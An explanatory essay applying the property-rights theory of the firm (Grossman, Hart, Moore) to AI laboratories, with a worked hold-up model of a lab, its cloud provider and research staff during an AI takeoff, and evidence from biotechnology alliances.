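# Residual control rights and the assets of AI laboratories: weights, compute and staff

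## What ownership means when a contract runs out

The property-rights theory of the firm, developed by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, is about what it means to own something and why it matters who the owner is. Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) set out the core of the theory, and Hart and Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) extended it to firms with many assets and employees. The theory starts from the fact that almost all real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not settle what happens in every situation that may arise. When something happens that the contract leaves open, somebody still has to decide what to do. In this theory, ownership is the right to make that decision.

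Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, depend heavily on such agreements. A laboratory may rent its chips from a cloud company, license its models to an investor and rely on researchers who are free to resign. These contracts often run for years, while what the models can do may change in a few months. Microsoft and OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, tried to provide for one such change in the partnership they began in 2019, through a clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

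### Why contracts are incomplete

Sometimes the parties do not think of an event. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The contract looks complete, but the parties presumably did not mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

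In other cases the parties know that something will come up but cannot describe it beforehand. In his Nobel lecture, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart imagines a power plant that opens next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two sign a long-term contract on quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody can tell in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the one that matters is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it. Grossman and Hart assume that there are typically too many possibilities to list in advance, but that only a few end up mattering and the parties can easily write those down afterwards.

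Contracts are also limited by what can be proved in court. Two business partners may both see that one of them has stopped trying but be unable to prove it to a judge. Contract theorists therefore distinguish what the parties can observe from what a court can verify. A clause that depends on something unverifiable is worth little, because nobody can enforce it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several further reasons why contracts are incomplete. Drafting takes time and money, and so does litigation over complicated terms. People may leave a matter open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge fill the gap. A party who knows something about the future may keep quiet, since asking for a clause would reveal it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper is about how to specify an AI system's goals. They compare the goal a designer writes down with an incomplete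 contract, because the designer also cannot spell out the right behaviour for every situation.

Economists have disputed whether any of this forces contracts to be incomplete. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that two people who both know a fact can often build it into a contract even if no court could check it. Hart explains their device with the coal mine. The mine manager announces her cost of supplying coal, and the plant either pays on that basis or challenges the figure. If the plant challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and is then offered a price halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she accepts, she shows that she overstated her cost, because at the cost she announced she would lose money on the sale, and the plant collects the fine. If she refuses, the challenge fails and the plant must pay a fine too. Knowing this, the manager does best to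 tell the truth, so the contract can tie her pay to her true cost whoever owns the mine.

This is a serious objection, and Hart does not claim to refute it in theory. He reports that the original theory survives if, among other things, the parties do not mind risk and cannot bring in third parties, but he is not comfortable with those assumptions. He replies instead that, eighteen years after the article, he knew of no contract that used such a device, and he concludes that people are not rational enough to write one. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, calls the question of why contracts are incomplete "the elephant in the room". The theory therefore rests more on the observation that contracts have gaps than on a proof that they must.

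### From Coase to the 2016 Nobel prize

The theory builds on an older question from Coase (1937), who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why, if prices can direct production, "is there any organization?" He noted that very small units of production did exist in the Lancashire cotton industry, where a weaver could rent power and a room and get looms and yarn on credit. He answered that using the market has its own costs, and that people bring an activity inside a firm when doing so is cheaper. He thought of the firm largely in terms of authority, since an employer can tell an employee what to do.

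In the 1970s Oliver Williamson, and separately Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, added that partners who have sunk money into a relationship can exploit each other, and that merging can reduce the danger. Grossman and Hart pointed out that this account did not explain why a merger would help, since an owner who sells her firm and stays on as an employee is as self-interested as before. It also did not explain what would keep firms from growing without limit if mergers always reduced the danger.

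Grossman and Hart asked why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it. Hart traces their answer to ten days of work in Grossman's office in Chicago in the summer of 1983. They concluded that a purchase gives the buyer the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and takes that right away from the seller. Both the benefit and the cost of a merger therefore come from this transfer of control. Moore considers this the distinctive contribution of the 1986 paper, since earlier writers had attributed the costs of large firms to something unrelated, such as managers' limited attention. He also explains that the theory predicts that the people whose contribution matters most should be owners, that assets that depend on each other should have one owner, and that unrelated assets should have different owners.

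Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Bengt Holmström. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) illustrates Hart's work with an invention that needs a particular machine and a distribution channel. The inventor, the machine operator or the distributor could own both. The best owner may well be the inventor, even if she knows little about production or distribution, because innovation is the hardest of the three activities to secure by contract and she most needs the bargaining strength that ownership brings.

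### Specific and residual control rights

Suppose Coase's weaver has a one-year lease that gives her the room and its power supply from seven to seven on weekdays. These are specific control rights, meaning rights over an asset that are spelled out in a contract. A merchant offers her a large order that she can finish in time only by working on Sundays. The lease does not mention Sundays, so the landlord decides whether she can use the room then. He has the residual control rights, which let him decide every use of the asset that no contract or law has settled.

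Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract does not cover. Whoever owns the press can agree or refuse. The same reasoning applies to intangible property. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a person may let an AI agent operate her account on an online platform, when she already has permission to do the same things by hand. They treat the platform's veto as a residual control right.

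Hart and Moore narrow the idea further by supposing that an owner's only power is to keep others away from the asset. The owner of a building decides who may enter, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who may see it. This power is enough for most of what the theory explains, because an owner who can exclude others can also set the terms on which they get access.

Under Grossman and Hart's definition, an owner keeps all the rights to use an asset that he has not voluntarily given away and that "the government or some other party has not taken by force." A firm that has pledged a machine to a bank, for example, may need the bank's consent to sell it. Moore remarks that the model describes power in a society with a legal structure, where courts uphold the owner's right. Somebody else may have control in fact, the practical ability to direct an asset whether or not the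 law grants it. A weaver who changes the locks on a workshop she doesn't own controls it until someone gets her out.

### Hold-up and the outside option

Now suppose the weaver spends the winter adapting her looms to the drive shaft in that building. This is a relationship-specific investment, meaning money or effort worth more with one partner than with any other. When the lease comes up for renewal, the landlord knows she would lose most of that work by moving, so he asks for double the rent. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence to demand better terms after the partner has invested.

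How much the landlord can raise the rent depends on the tenant's outside option, which is what she can earn without him. She can refuse almost any increase if there is an empty room with the same kind of shaft across the street, but she will probably pay if the nearest one is in another town. The landlord has an outside option too, and he can demand more if other tenants are waiting. The power plant in Hart's example has a poor outside option because it would have to haul coal from a distant mine, so the mine next door can charge a high price for switching to coal with less ash.

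On this theory, most of the damage happens before any dispute. Even if the plant's owner doesn't foresee the dispute over ash, he can expect disputes of some kind, so he may build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs. That location makes him less dependent on any one mine, but it also makes the whole arrangement less productive.

He could also buy the mine, order the manager to dig low-ash coal, and replace her if she refused. But the manager, who may have owned the mine before, would then need his permission to try an idea for running it better, and he could demand a share of the gains in return. She would therefore have less reason to look for such ideas. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on whose investment matters more and on whether the owner could really replace her. If nobody else can run the mine, Hart notes, she can hold up the new owner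 by demanding a huge salary increase, and the purchase will have gained him little.

The 1986 and 1990 models assume that once the unforeseen event has occurred, both sides understand it and renegotiate without friction, so that the right thing happens in the end and only the division of the gains is at stake. Moore regards this as a weakness because, looking around the world, he thinks the waste after the event is even more important than the investments people fail to make before it.

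### Ownership, profit shares and votes

Hart and Moore distinguish owning a company from receiving part of its profits, which people often also call ownership. A firm that wants some of another firm's profits can obtain them by contract; it needs to buy the other firm only if it wants to control the assets. Likewise, an owner can promise away much of the income from a machine and still decide what to do with it. Grossman and Hart give the example of eighteenth-century shoemaking, when much of the work moved from workers' homes to factories. An employer could pay by the piece in either place, but the move changed who owned the machines.

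Shareholders in a corporation hold control collectively and delegate it to a board of directors. A vote gives its holder a say in who exercises the residual control rights, but not the power to exercise them. Someone with a third of the profits and no votes cannot block a decision that the contract leaves open, whereas a founder with a small financial stake and a majority of the votes can choose the people who make it. Hart explains that investors ask for votes because a profit share alone leaves them exposed to a manager who pays herself a large salary or holds on to her job when someone else would do it better.

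A contract can also transfer control when an agreed condition is met. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 why an investor and an entrepreneur might want this, and Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg later found such terms in venture capital contracts. In some of those contracts, Hart reports, the investor takes control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and gives up most of his control rights if the company does very well. Accountants can measure these triggers and courts can check them.

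### Weights, compute and staff

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma describe AI as a stack of separate components held by different parties with competing interests. They list eight components, including training data and source code. Of these, the weights, the compute and the staff give laboratories and their partners the most to bargain over. A laboratory can hold each of these three in different ways.

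Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. A laboratory can keep the weights secret on its own machines and sell only the model's answers. It can license a copy to a partner for certain purposes until a certain date, which gives the partner specific control rights. Or it can publish them. Any number of people can run the same weights at once, so a laboratory that hands over a copy can still use its own, unlike a landlord who lets a room. But it loses some of its power to exclude others, because a licensee that has promised not to use the model in a given way may still have the file on its servers. Nobel and colleagues point out that after publication the developer can no longer update the copies or enforce safeguards on them. If ownership consists of keeping others out, as in Hart and Moore's version, then ownership of weights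 depends on keeping them secret.

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that train and run models. It is much more like the weaver's workshop. A chip in use for one company's model is not available to another company, and a laboratory can own its chips or rent them. A laboratory that rents has specific rights to a set amount of capacity for a set time. The company that runs the data centre decides everything else. It can also cut the laboratory off immediately, lawfully or not, and the laboratory would then have to go to court.

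Staff differ from other assets because a laboratory can employ them but cannot own them. Economists call the skill and knowledge that stay with a person inalienable human capital. An employer can dismiss a researcher, and a contract may restrict where she goes next, but nobody can take her expertise away and give it to someone else. Hart observes that this makes a project consisting mainly of human capital difficult to finance, because the people in it can threaten to leave once the investor has paid.

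Owning the other assets gives some indirect hold over staff. Hart and Moore give the example of a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one rich customer, a tycoon. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that makes the cruise worth 240 to the tycoon but has no value to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must afterwards bargain with both of them, and an equal three-way split gives him 80, so he does not learn it. If the tycoon owns it, he and the chef can hire another skipper, so the chef gets half, or 120, which more than covers his cost. Neither owner can command what the chef knows, but who owns the yacht determines whether he acquires the skill. Researchers whose work requires a large cluster of chips and unpublished weights depend in a similar way on whoever can deny them access, unless a competitor offers them the same.

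Weights, compute and staff are complementary assets, worth more together than apart. Strictly complementary assets are worth nothing apart. Weights are worth almost nothing without compute, although the chips could run another model. The boundary between what staff know and what a laboratory owns can also move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI moves know-how from people's heads into databases and weights, which an owner can store centrally and copy at negligible cost. In their example of a café chain, the local manager should own the shop and its ovens while only she knows the neighbourhood's tastes. Once headquarters can obtain the same knowledge, the case for central ownership grows stronger.

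### Takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, mainly because AI does the research that improves AI. Better models make research faster, and faster research yields better models, for as long as other limits, such as the supply of chips, allow. The term describes the speed of progress, whereas AGI and what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call transformative AI, systems able to perform all the cognitive work that humans can, are levels of capability. A laboratory could reach either level gradually, without a takeoff.

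A partnership agreement is likely to leave out a takeoff, even though people in the industry discuss the possibility openly. They can foresee that one might happen without knowing when, how fast, or in which laboratory. To write a clause, they would have to say how much acceleration counts, how to measure it, and whether it still counts if people choose the research questions. The evidence would consist largely of a laboratory's internal records and its staff's judgement of how much work the models were doing, which an outside partner may not see and a court would struggle to assess. The venture capitalist's trigger, by contrast, is a line in the accounts. A laboratory may also have a reason not to ask for a clause. If its researchers expect a takeoff sooner than its cloud provider does, asking would reveal that, and the provider might raise its price.

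The gap would matter more than most during a takeoff. The parties would have set rents, licence fees and expiry dates when a month of compute had an ordinary value, but a month during a takeoff might be worth many times as much to the laboratory or a rival. That would create a strong incentive for hold-up. In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties can renegotiate at no cost and have time to do so before anyone must act. But if AI models improved substantially in the weeks lawyers need to agree on new terms, the owner of the chips or the holder of the weights would be making decisions in the meantime, some of them hard to undo.

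## A worked model of a lab, a cloud company and research staff

If a laboratory and its cloud provider expect the provider to demand better terms during a takeoff, both will act on that expectation long before any takeoff happens. Property-rights theory links the later bargain to the earlier spending in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### The order of events

The parties first decide who will own which assets. Each party invests in the relationship at its own expense. They then learn what has happened, for example that a new kind of model needs far more chips than anyone expected. They bargain over what to do and how to divide the proceeds, and finally they produce.

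Grossman and Hart assume, for simplicity, that the first contract settles none of the later production decisions, so it mainly allocates ownership. They also assume that neither this contract nor any later one can cover the investments, because no court could verify them. The theory needs this second assumption because, as Hart notes, if a contract could cover the investments, the coal mine could pay the power plant in advance to build next door, and the distortion would disappear. A contract between a laboratory and a cloud company can specify a sum of money or a number of chips. It is harder to specify how much effort the cloud company's engineers should put into learning why the laboratory's training runs fail, or how far the laboratory's researchers should go in designing models around the cloud company's hardware.

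Like the owner of the power plant, the parties can predict roughly how they will fare in the later bargain, and they invest accordingly. Hart and Moore see no inconsistency between this foresight and an incomplete contract, because a contract covering every possibility may cost too much to write, even for people who fully understand what they will lose without one.

### An example with invented numbers

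A laboratory trains and runs its models on a cloud company's chips. The laboratory spends x on adapting its research to those chips, which adds 8√x to the value the two can produce together. The cloud company spends y on learning to serve this particular laboratory, which adds 4√y. The square roots make returns diminish. The laboratory's first unit of spending adds 8, but it must spend four units to add 16. For now, the research staff count as part of the laboratory.

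Suppose somebody could order the laboratory and the cloud company to invest the amounts that create the most value after costs. When the laboratory has spent x, one more unit adds about 4/√x, so it should keep spending until 4/√x falls to 1, at x = 16. That spending creates 32, or 16 after costs. When the cloud company has spent y, one more unit adds about 2/√y, so its ideal amount is 4, which creates 8, or 4 after costs. The best possible total is therefore 20.

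Nobody can give that order, so each side invests with the coming bargain in mind. If talks break down, each can still earn some share of its own return without the other. Call this share θ, and let it differ between the two. The laboratory's outside option is then θ times 8√x. If the two agree, they produce more than their outside options add up to, and they split the difference equally. The part of the laboratory's receipts that depends on its own investment is

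θ·8√x + ½(1 − θ)·8√x = 4(1 + θ)√x.

One more unit of spending brings the laboratory about 2(1 + θ)/√x. The laboratory keeps spending until this return equals 1, so √x = 2(1 + θ). The same steps for the cloud company, with its own θ, give √y = 1 + θ.

The laboratory therefore spends 4 if θ is 0 and 9 if θ is ½. It spends the ideal 16 only if θ is 1, which means that its investment would be worth just as much without this partner. As Moore describes it, each party gives equal weight to the joint result and to its outside option. Hart and Moore prove that, on their assumptions, people never invest more than the ideal amount, whoever owns the assets, and generally invest less. In this example, the shortfall reduces net value by a fraction ((1 − θ)/2)² of its ideal level. That fraction is a quarter when θ is 0 and a sixteenth when θ is ½, so an outside option worth half of a party's return recovers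 three quarters of the loss.

Ownership matters because it helps to determine θ. If the laboratory owns both the weights and the compute, it can hire somebody else to run the data centre and still earn, say, half its return. The cloud company's engineers cannot use what they know about serving this laboratory if the laboratory shuts them out. If the cloud company owns both, the positions reverse. If each owns one asset, θ depends on whether the weights can run elsewhere and whether the chips can earn as much with another customer.

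| Arrangement | Laboratory's θ | Cloud company's θ | Laboratory invests | Cloud company invests | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest ideally | – | – | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Laboratory owns weights and compute | ½ | 0 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Cloud company owns weights and compute | 0 | ½ | 4 | 2.25 | 15.75 |
| Separate owners, no substitutes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Separate owners, each can find other partners | ½ | ½ | 9 | 2.25 | 18.75 |

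When the laboratory owns everything, for example, the two produce 28 together. The laboratory could earn 12 alone and the cloud company nothing, so agreement adds 16, which they split equally. The laboratory therefore gets 20 and the cloud company 8. After subtracting what each spent, the laboratory keeps 11 and the cloud company 7.

If the cloud company owns everything, the laboratory keeps 5.5 and the cloud company 10.25. The cloud company would prefer this, although the total is lower than when the laboratory owns everything. But if the cloud company starts out owning both assets, giving them up costs it 3.25 and gains the laboratory 5.5, so a sale at any price in between leaves both better off. Hart and Moore assume that the parties make such trades at the outset and so arrive at whichever arrangement produces the most in total.

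Grossman and Hart argue that an owner cannot bind himself to intervene only when that helps both sides. Such a promise would have to list the occasions on which he may not intervene, and his residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could list in advance. The cloud company therefore could not avoid the sale by keeping the assets and promising to treat the laboratory as though it were still independent.

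### Which assets belong together

Weights and chips that are useless without each other are strictly complementary. If they have different owners, neither party can do anything alone, and the total is 15. If the laboratory owns the chips as well as the weights, its θ rises to ½ and it invests more. The cloud company loses nothing in bargaining, since the chips alone gave it no outside option, and the total rises to 18. If the cloud company owns both instead, the total rises only to 15.75. Hart and Moore prove that strictly complementary assets should have a single owner, for any number of people and assets. A person benefits from either asset only as part of a group that controls both, and dividing the two between owners leaves fewer such groups. The proof does not show who the single owner should be.

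The conclusion reverses when each side can find other partners. Separate ownership then yields 18.75, and buying the chips would give the laboratory control of something it could mostly replace. The purchase would cut the cloud company's θ to 0, which would lower the total by 0.75. It would raise the total overall only if the laboratory's own θ rose from ½ to more than ¾. Hart and Moore show that when two sets of people and assets contribute nothing to each other, a merger only weakens incentives. Moore thinks separate ownership is usually best, and he sees the theory as an argument for markets as much as an account of firms.

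A merger can also hurt a company that takes no part in it. Hart and Moore consider three firms, two of which are close substitutes as partners for the third. If those two merge, the third loses its alternative partner and invests less. Suppose the cloud provider buys the only other provider the laboratory could use. The laboratory's θ falls from ½ to 0, and the net value of its investment drops from 15 to 12, even though ownership of the weights has not changed.

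### Whose investment matters most

In the example, the laboratory's investment is more important, because at its ideal level it is worth 16 after costs, while the cloud company's is worth 4. Ownership that raises θ from 0 to ½ therefore adds 3 if the laboratory is the owner but only 0.75 if the cloud company is. If the cloud company's investment were the one that added 8√y, the cloud company should be the owner. Hart and Moore show that if only one person invests, that person should own all the assets, because having access to them no matter who else leaves gives her the strongest reason to invest.

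Suppose, however, that the laboratory's researchers are in such demand that it would earn half its return elsewhere even if it owned nothing. Its θ is then ½ under any arrangement, and ownership would not change what it does. Giving both assets to the cloud company raises that company's θ to ½ as well, and the total reaches 18.75, compared with 18 if the laboratory owns them. The theory therefore favours ownership by a party whose effort is both valuable and sensitive to whether it has access to the asset, rather than by the larger contributor as such.

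### Mutual vetoes

The laboratory and the cloud company might put the weights and the chips into a joint venture in which neither can act without the other's consent. In the model this is as bad as splitting complementary assets, because neither can use the assets alone. Both have a θ of 0, and the total is 15. Hart and Moore conclude that no more than one person should hold a veto over an asset.

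Suppose that an investor with nothing more to contribute can also veto any use of the assets, and that the three parties split the gains equally. The laboratory and the cloud company now each expect to keep only a third of what their own investment adds, and the total falls further, to about 11.1. Zhang and Xu find the same effect in their model of AI agents, where a platform's power to block an agent reduces what users and the agent's developer invest in it.

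Hart and Moore do find a use for an outsider who cannot block a decision alone. Suppose two people's investments both depend on one asset, and a newcomer could replace either person. If one of them owns the asset, the owner keeps all of the return on her investment and the other keeps half. If the two of them and a neutral outsider vote by majority, each investor keeps two thirds. Majority voting can therefore be better than single ownership when both investments matter. Hart and Moore add that drawing lots for ownership would be better still, because the outsider would then take no share.

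The case against vetoes also depends on what people invest in. Hart and Moore assume that an investment improves the investor's own skill and leaves the assets unchanged. They acknowledge that joint ownership may be better when two people build an asset together to sell, because a partner with no claim on the proceeds has no reason to help. Weights resemble such an asset, since much of a laboratory's spending on training goes into them. Suppose the example's investments go entirely into weights that the owner will sell. If the laboratory is sole owner, it invests the ideal amount, the cloud company invests nothing, and the total is 16. With equal shares, the total is 15. But if the cloud company's investment were as productive as the laboratory's, equal shares would yield 24 and sole ownership would still yield 16.

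### Indispensable people and research staff

So far the laboratory has been a single party, but an asset is sometimes useless without a particular person. Suppose nobody can use the weights or the chips without the laboratory's chief scientist, who is a part-owner and will stay with the laboratory. If the cloud company owns both assets, its θ falls from ½ to 0, because it could not use the model without her, and the total drops from 15.75 to 15. If the laboratory owns them, the total remains 18. Hart and Moore's general result is that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. The others lose nothing by giving it up, since it gave them no outside option without her, and owning it can only strengthen her own reasons to invest.

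She should own it even if she makes no investment herself. In the yacht example, suppose the skipper can also add 240 to the value of the cruise, at a cost of 100, by learning the history of the islands. If the chef owns the yacht, he learns his cuisine, but the skipper does not study because he would have to share the gain with both the chef and the tycoon. If the skipper owns it, only he invests. If the tycoon owns it, each man needs only the tycoon's agreement, so both invest. The gain after costs is then 280 instead of 140, although the tycoon only buys the cruise.

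When several people are all indispensable, ownership loses its effect, because each of them can stop the project whoever owns the assets. Hart and Moore think it more realistic that a project depends on a group of skilled people and could survive the loss of a few. They show that if the project needs more than half of the group, control should go to a simple majority vote of its members. This result provides a rationale for partnerships and workers' cooperatives. It also implies that if nobody could improve a laboratory's models after most of its researchers left, the researchers should decide by majority vote what happens to the weights and the chips.

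Ownership also lets an employer dismiss staff selectively. A cloud company that is unhappy with one of the laboratory's researchers can only stop dealing with the whole laboratory. If it owned the laboratory's assets, it could dismiss that researcher and keep the others. According to Hart and Moore, this is why employees tend to act in the interest of whoever controls the assets they need, even without instructions.

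A takeover affects the acquired firm's employees in two ways. They gain because they can now bargain with one owner over the use of both firms' assets. They lose if their work depends on their old boss, because he no longer controls the asset they use and they must bargain with both him and the new owner. Hart and Moore show that the staff's incentive to invest falls if the old boss is indispensable to the asset. Researchers who have spent years on one scientist's approach would be in this position if a company bought the weights and that scientist became an employee.

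### Dividing the gains from a takeoff

Now suppose that the investments are in the past and a takeoff begins. The laboratory and the cloud company can produce 100 if they go on working together, and they have no agreement about how to share it. Each receives its outside option plus half of what remains, so the laboratory gets

50 + ½ × (laboratory's outside option − cloud company's outside option).

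The laboratory therefore gains 5 if its outside option rises by 10 or if the cloud company's falls by 10.

| Situation | Laboratory's outside option | Cloud company's outside option | Laboratory gets | Cloud company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory can move its weights to other chips | 60 | 5 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| No replacement chips in time | 0 | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| No replacement chips, and the cloud company holds a licensed copy | 0 | 70 | 15 | 85 |

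If the laboratory can move, it would lose 40 of the 100 by doing so, through delay and the cost of adapting to other hardware. The cloud company could then rent the empty chips to ordinary customers for 5. Agreement is worth 35 more than separating, and an equal split of that gain leaves the laboratory with 77.5.

If every other provider has already sold its capacity, the laboratory has the same weights, staff and legal rights but cannot use them in time. Its outside option falls to 0 and its share to 47.5. The shortage has made the cloud company's chips, which were easy to replace, strictly complementary to the laboratory's assets. Separate ownership of strictly complementary assets gives the lowest total in the investment example, but the parties may have chosen it when substitutes were plentiful.

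The laboratory does much worse if the cloud company also has a copy of the weights and a licence to keep using them. The cloud company can then run the model on its own chips and make 70 without the laboratory. The laboratory still gets 15, because its researchers can raise the total to 100. The licence is a specific control right, and the laboratory still owns the weights. The laboratory's position is weaker because the cloud company has both the licence and the chips. A licensee without chips would also need to find computing capacity.

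These differences suggest what an early clause might be worth. In a takeoff, a guaranteed reserve of chips that kept the laboratory's outside option at 60 would be worth 30 to it, and the licence would cost it 32.5. If the laboratory thought there was a one in ten chance of a takeoff while the licence ran, it should have asked for about 3.25 more when it signed, apart from any other reason to charge for the licence. The cloud company should have been willing to pay that if it thought the same. If the two disagree about the chance, the one that thinks a takeoff more likely can buy the right it wants cheaply.

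A party that expects a poor share may change what it invests in, as well as how much. Hart and Moore give a case where a person chooses which skill to learn, at no cost to herself. If an indispensable partner owns the asset, she leans towards a skill that would serve the two of them without the third member of the group, although another skill would suit all three. Contrary to the usual rule, it would be better for someone who is not indispensable to own the asset. A laboratory might similarly design its models to run tolerably on any provider's chips, although they would run best if designed for its partner's. These models would be worse for the partnership but worth having in a takeoff.

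### Bargaining, enforcement and cash

The equal split is an assumption. A cloud company with more patience or better negotiators might take three quarters of the gain, and the laboratory without replacement chips would then get 23.75 instead of 47.5. Hart and Moore use a more general rule, the Shapley value, which works for any number of parties. Each party receives what it would add, on average, if the parties arrived in random order. If the laboratory that can move arrives first, it adds its outside option of 60. If it arrives second, it adds 95 to the cloud company's 5. The average is 77.5, so with two parties the rule gives an equal split of the gain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply the same rule to a headquarters and two local managers, but restrict which of these parties can team up. With research staff as a separate party, the laboratory, the cloud company and the staff would divide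 the gains of a takeoff.

Hart and Moore are fairly confident that their main results don't depend on the Shapley value. If each investment is a yes-or-no choice, they need only assume that a person's share shrinks as the number of people whose agreement she needs grows. Moore is more worried. He cites David de Meza and Ben Lockwood's 1998 finding that the predictions can change radically if outside options enter the bargain differently. Under their rule, a party's outside option counts only if it exceeds half of the joint value, because otherwise the threat to leave isn't credible. No outside option is that large in the investment example. A laboratory that owned everything could earn 4√x alone, but half of the joint value is 4√x + 2√y. Each side would therefore expect half whoever owned the assets, and all four ownership arrangements would yield 15.

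The rule would also change how the 100 is divided. The laboratory that can move would get 60, the laboratory without chips would get 50, and the laboratory facing a licensee with its own copy would get 30. The order is the same, but the shares are closer together. Which rule is more realistic depends partly on what happens during the dispute. The rule described here is plausible if a party can use its outside option only by leaving for good. If the cloud company can run its licensed copy throughout the dispute, it gains from delay, and an equal split of the surplus above the outside options fits better.

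The model also leaves out reputation, which might restrain a party in a strong bargaining position, because Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as happening once. A cloud company with many other customers may not want to be known for demanding too much from one of them, although that concern would probably weaken if a single bargain were worth more than the rest of its business. The model also assumes that both parties know everything relevant when they bargain. A cloud company that could not tell whether the joint value was 100 or 30 might demand more than the laboratory could sensibly pay, and the two could fail to agree.

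Hold-up may also sometimes do good. Hart and Moore assume that more assets and more partners always make a person's investment more productive. Without this assumption, people may invest too much, and dividing complementary assets or keeping them from an indispensable partner can then help by discouraging investment.

Failed agreements would cause large losses in a takeoff. Hart and Moore suggest a rough way to allow for them: assume that any bargain fails with some small probability, even when both sides would gain from it. If that probability were one in ten, the laboratory and the cloud company would lose 3.5 on average when the laboratory can move, since a breakdown loses them 35 in total. Without replacement chips, a breakdown loses them 95, so the average loss is 9.5. The best arrangement is then roughly the one that requires the fewest new agreements. This again puts complementary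 assets under one owner and favours ownership by people whose consent everyone needs anyway, so those two results do not depend only on earlier investment.

Hart and Moore also assume that the parties can enforce whatever ownership they agreed on, which may not hold in a fast takeoff.

Finally, nobody in the model runs short of cash, so the laboratory can buy the assets from the cloud company at the start for between 3.25 and 5.5. If it had only 2 to spend, the assets would stay with the cloud company, even though the total would be 2.25 higher if the laboratory owned them. Hart describes a related problem in Aghion and Bolton's model, where a manager who values her project for its own sake cannot afford to pay an investor to leave it alone. In a takeoff, the laboratory without replacement chips may have to pay before its new models earn anything. If it can raise only 4, and the cloud company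 can get 5 from other customers and doesn't trust a promise of later payment, the chips will go to the other customers, and the laboratory and the cloud company will together lose 95.

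## Tests of the theory in biotechnology, trucking and the laboratory

In the worked model, a laboratory that is short of cash can fail to buy the assets it should own. Economists found signs of the same problem in biotechnology contracts. Since the 1980s, small biotechnology research firms have signed alliances with much larger drug companies. The drug company usually pays at the start and sells the drug at the end, and the small firm does most of the research. Microsoft's funding of OpenAI from 2019 followed a similar pattern.

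### Who gets control in a biotechnology alliance

Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, applied property-rights theory to research. In their model, a research unit works for a customer on an innovation that nobody can describe in advance, so the contract can do little more than assign ownership of the result. Suppose a drug would be worth 100 if the small firm developing it owned it, but only 70 if the large company did, because the researchers would have less reason to try. As owner, the small firm would sell the drug to the large company and they would split the 100 equally. The large company would get 70 by owning the drug itself, so it would give up ownership only if the small firm paid it at least 20. The small firm would be willing to pay that for a gain of 50, but it may not have the money. The large company then keeps ownership, and their combined gain is 30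 lower.

Josh Lerner and Robert Merges (1998) tested this prediction of Aghion and Tirole's model in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, using 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995. They found that research firms with more money kept more of the control rights. They listed 25 rights that a contract might give to the financing company, such as managing the clinical trials, marketing the product alone or shelving the project, and counted how many each contract gave it. The *Supplemental Materials* to the article show a correlation of about −0.2 between this count and the research firm's cash, assets or shareholders' equity. In one regression, an extra 100 million dollars of equity went with roughly one fewer right for the financing company. The relationship is statistically significant, but the regression explains only about 5 per cent of the variation between contracts. The count also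 gives a seat on the board the same weight as control of the trials.

Lerner and Merges's case studies show how companies bargained over control. In January 1978 ALZA, a Californian drug-delivery company, had little more than 1 million dollars in the bank and was spending 2 million a month more than it earned. It signed an alliance with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which received eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80 per cent of the votes and the power to block any other alliance. In 1991 ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic ran short of money. So it sold shares to the public seven months before signing with Marion Merrell Dow, and it kept an equal say in planning American marketing.

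Efficiency also affected who received control. When Repligen and Eli Lilly agreed in 1992 to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, Repligen received most of the control over developing the main drug, which it knew best. Lilly, which had long experience selling drugs, took charge of marketing. Repligen also wanted to handle manufacturing, and it accepted a lower royalty in the same negotiations.

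Some of the results do not fit Aghion and Tirole's model. Contracts should be least complete at the start of a project, when nobody can yet describe the drug. Lerner and Merges therefore expected the research firm's control to matter most then, but financing companies held more rights in early-stage projects. They suggest that other factors, such as a lack of money, may explain this. They also found that research firms with more patents ceded more rights to the financing company if they were poor, and fewer if they were rich. This made them doubt whether the parties design alliances to maximise joint value. A poor firm with good patents may have more that a partner wants to take.

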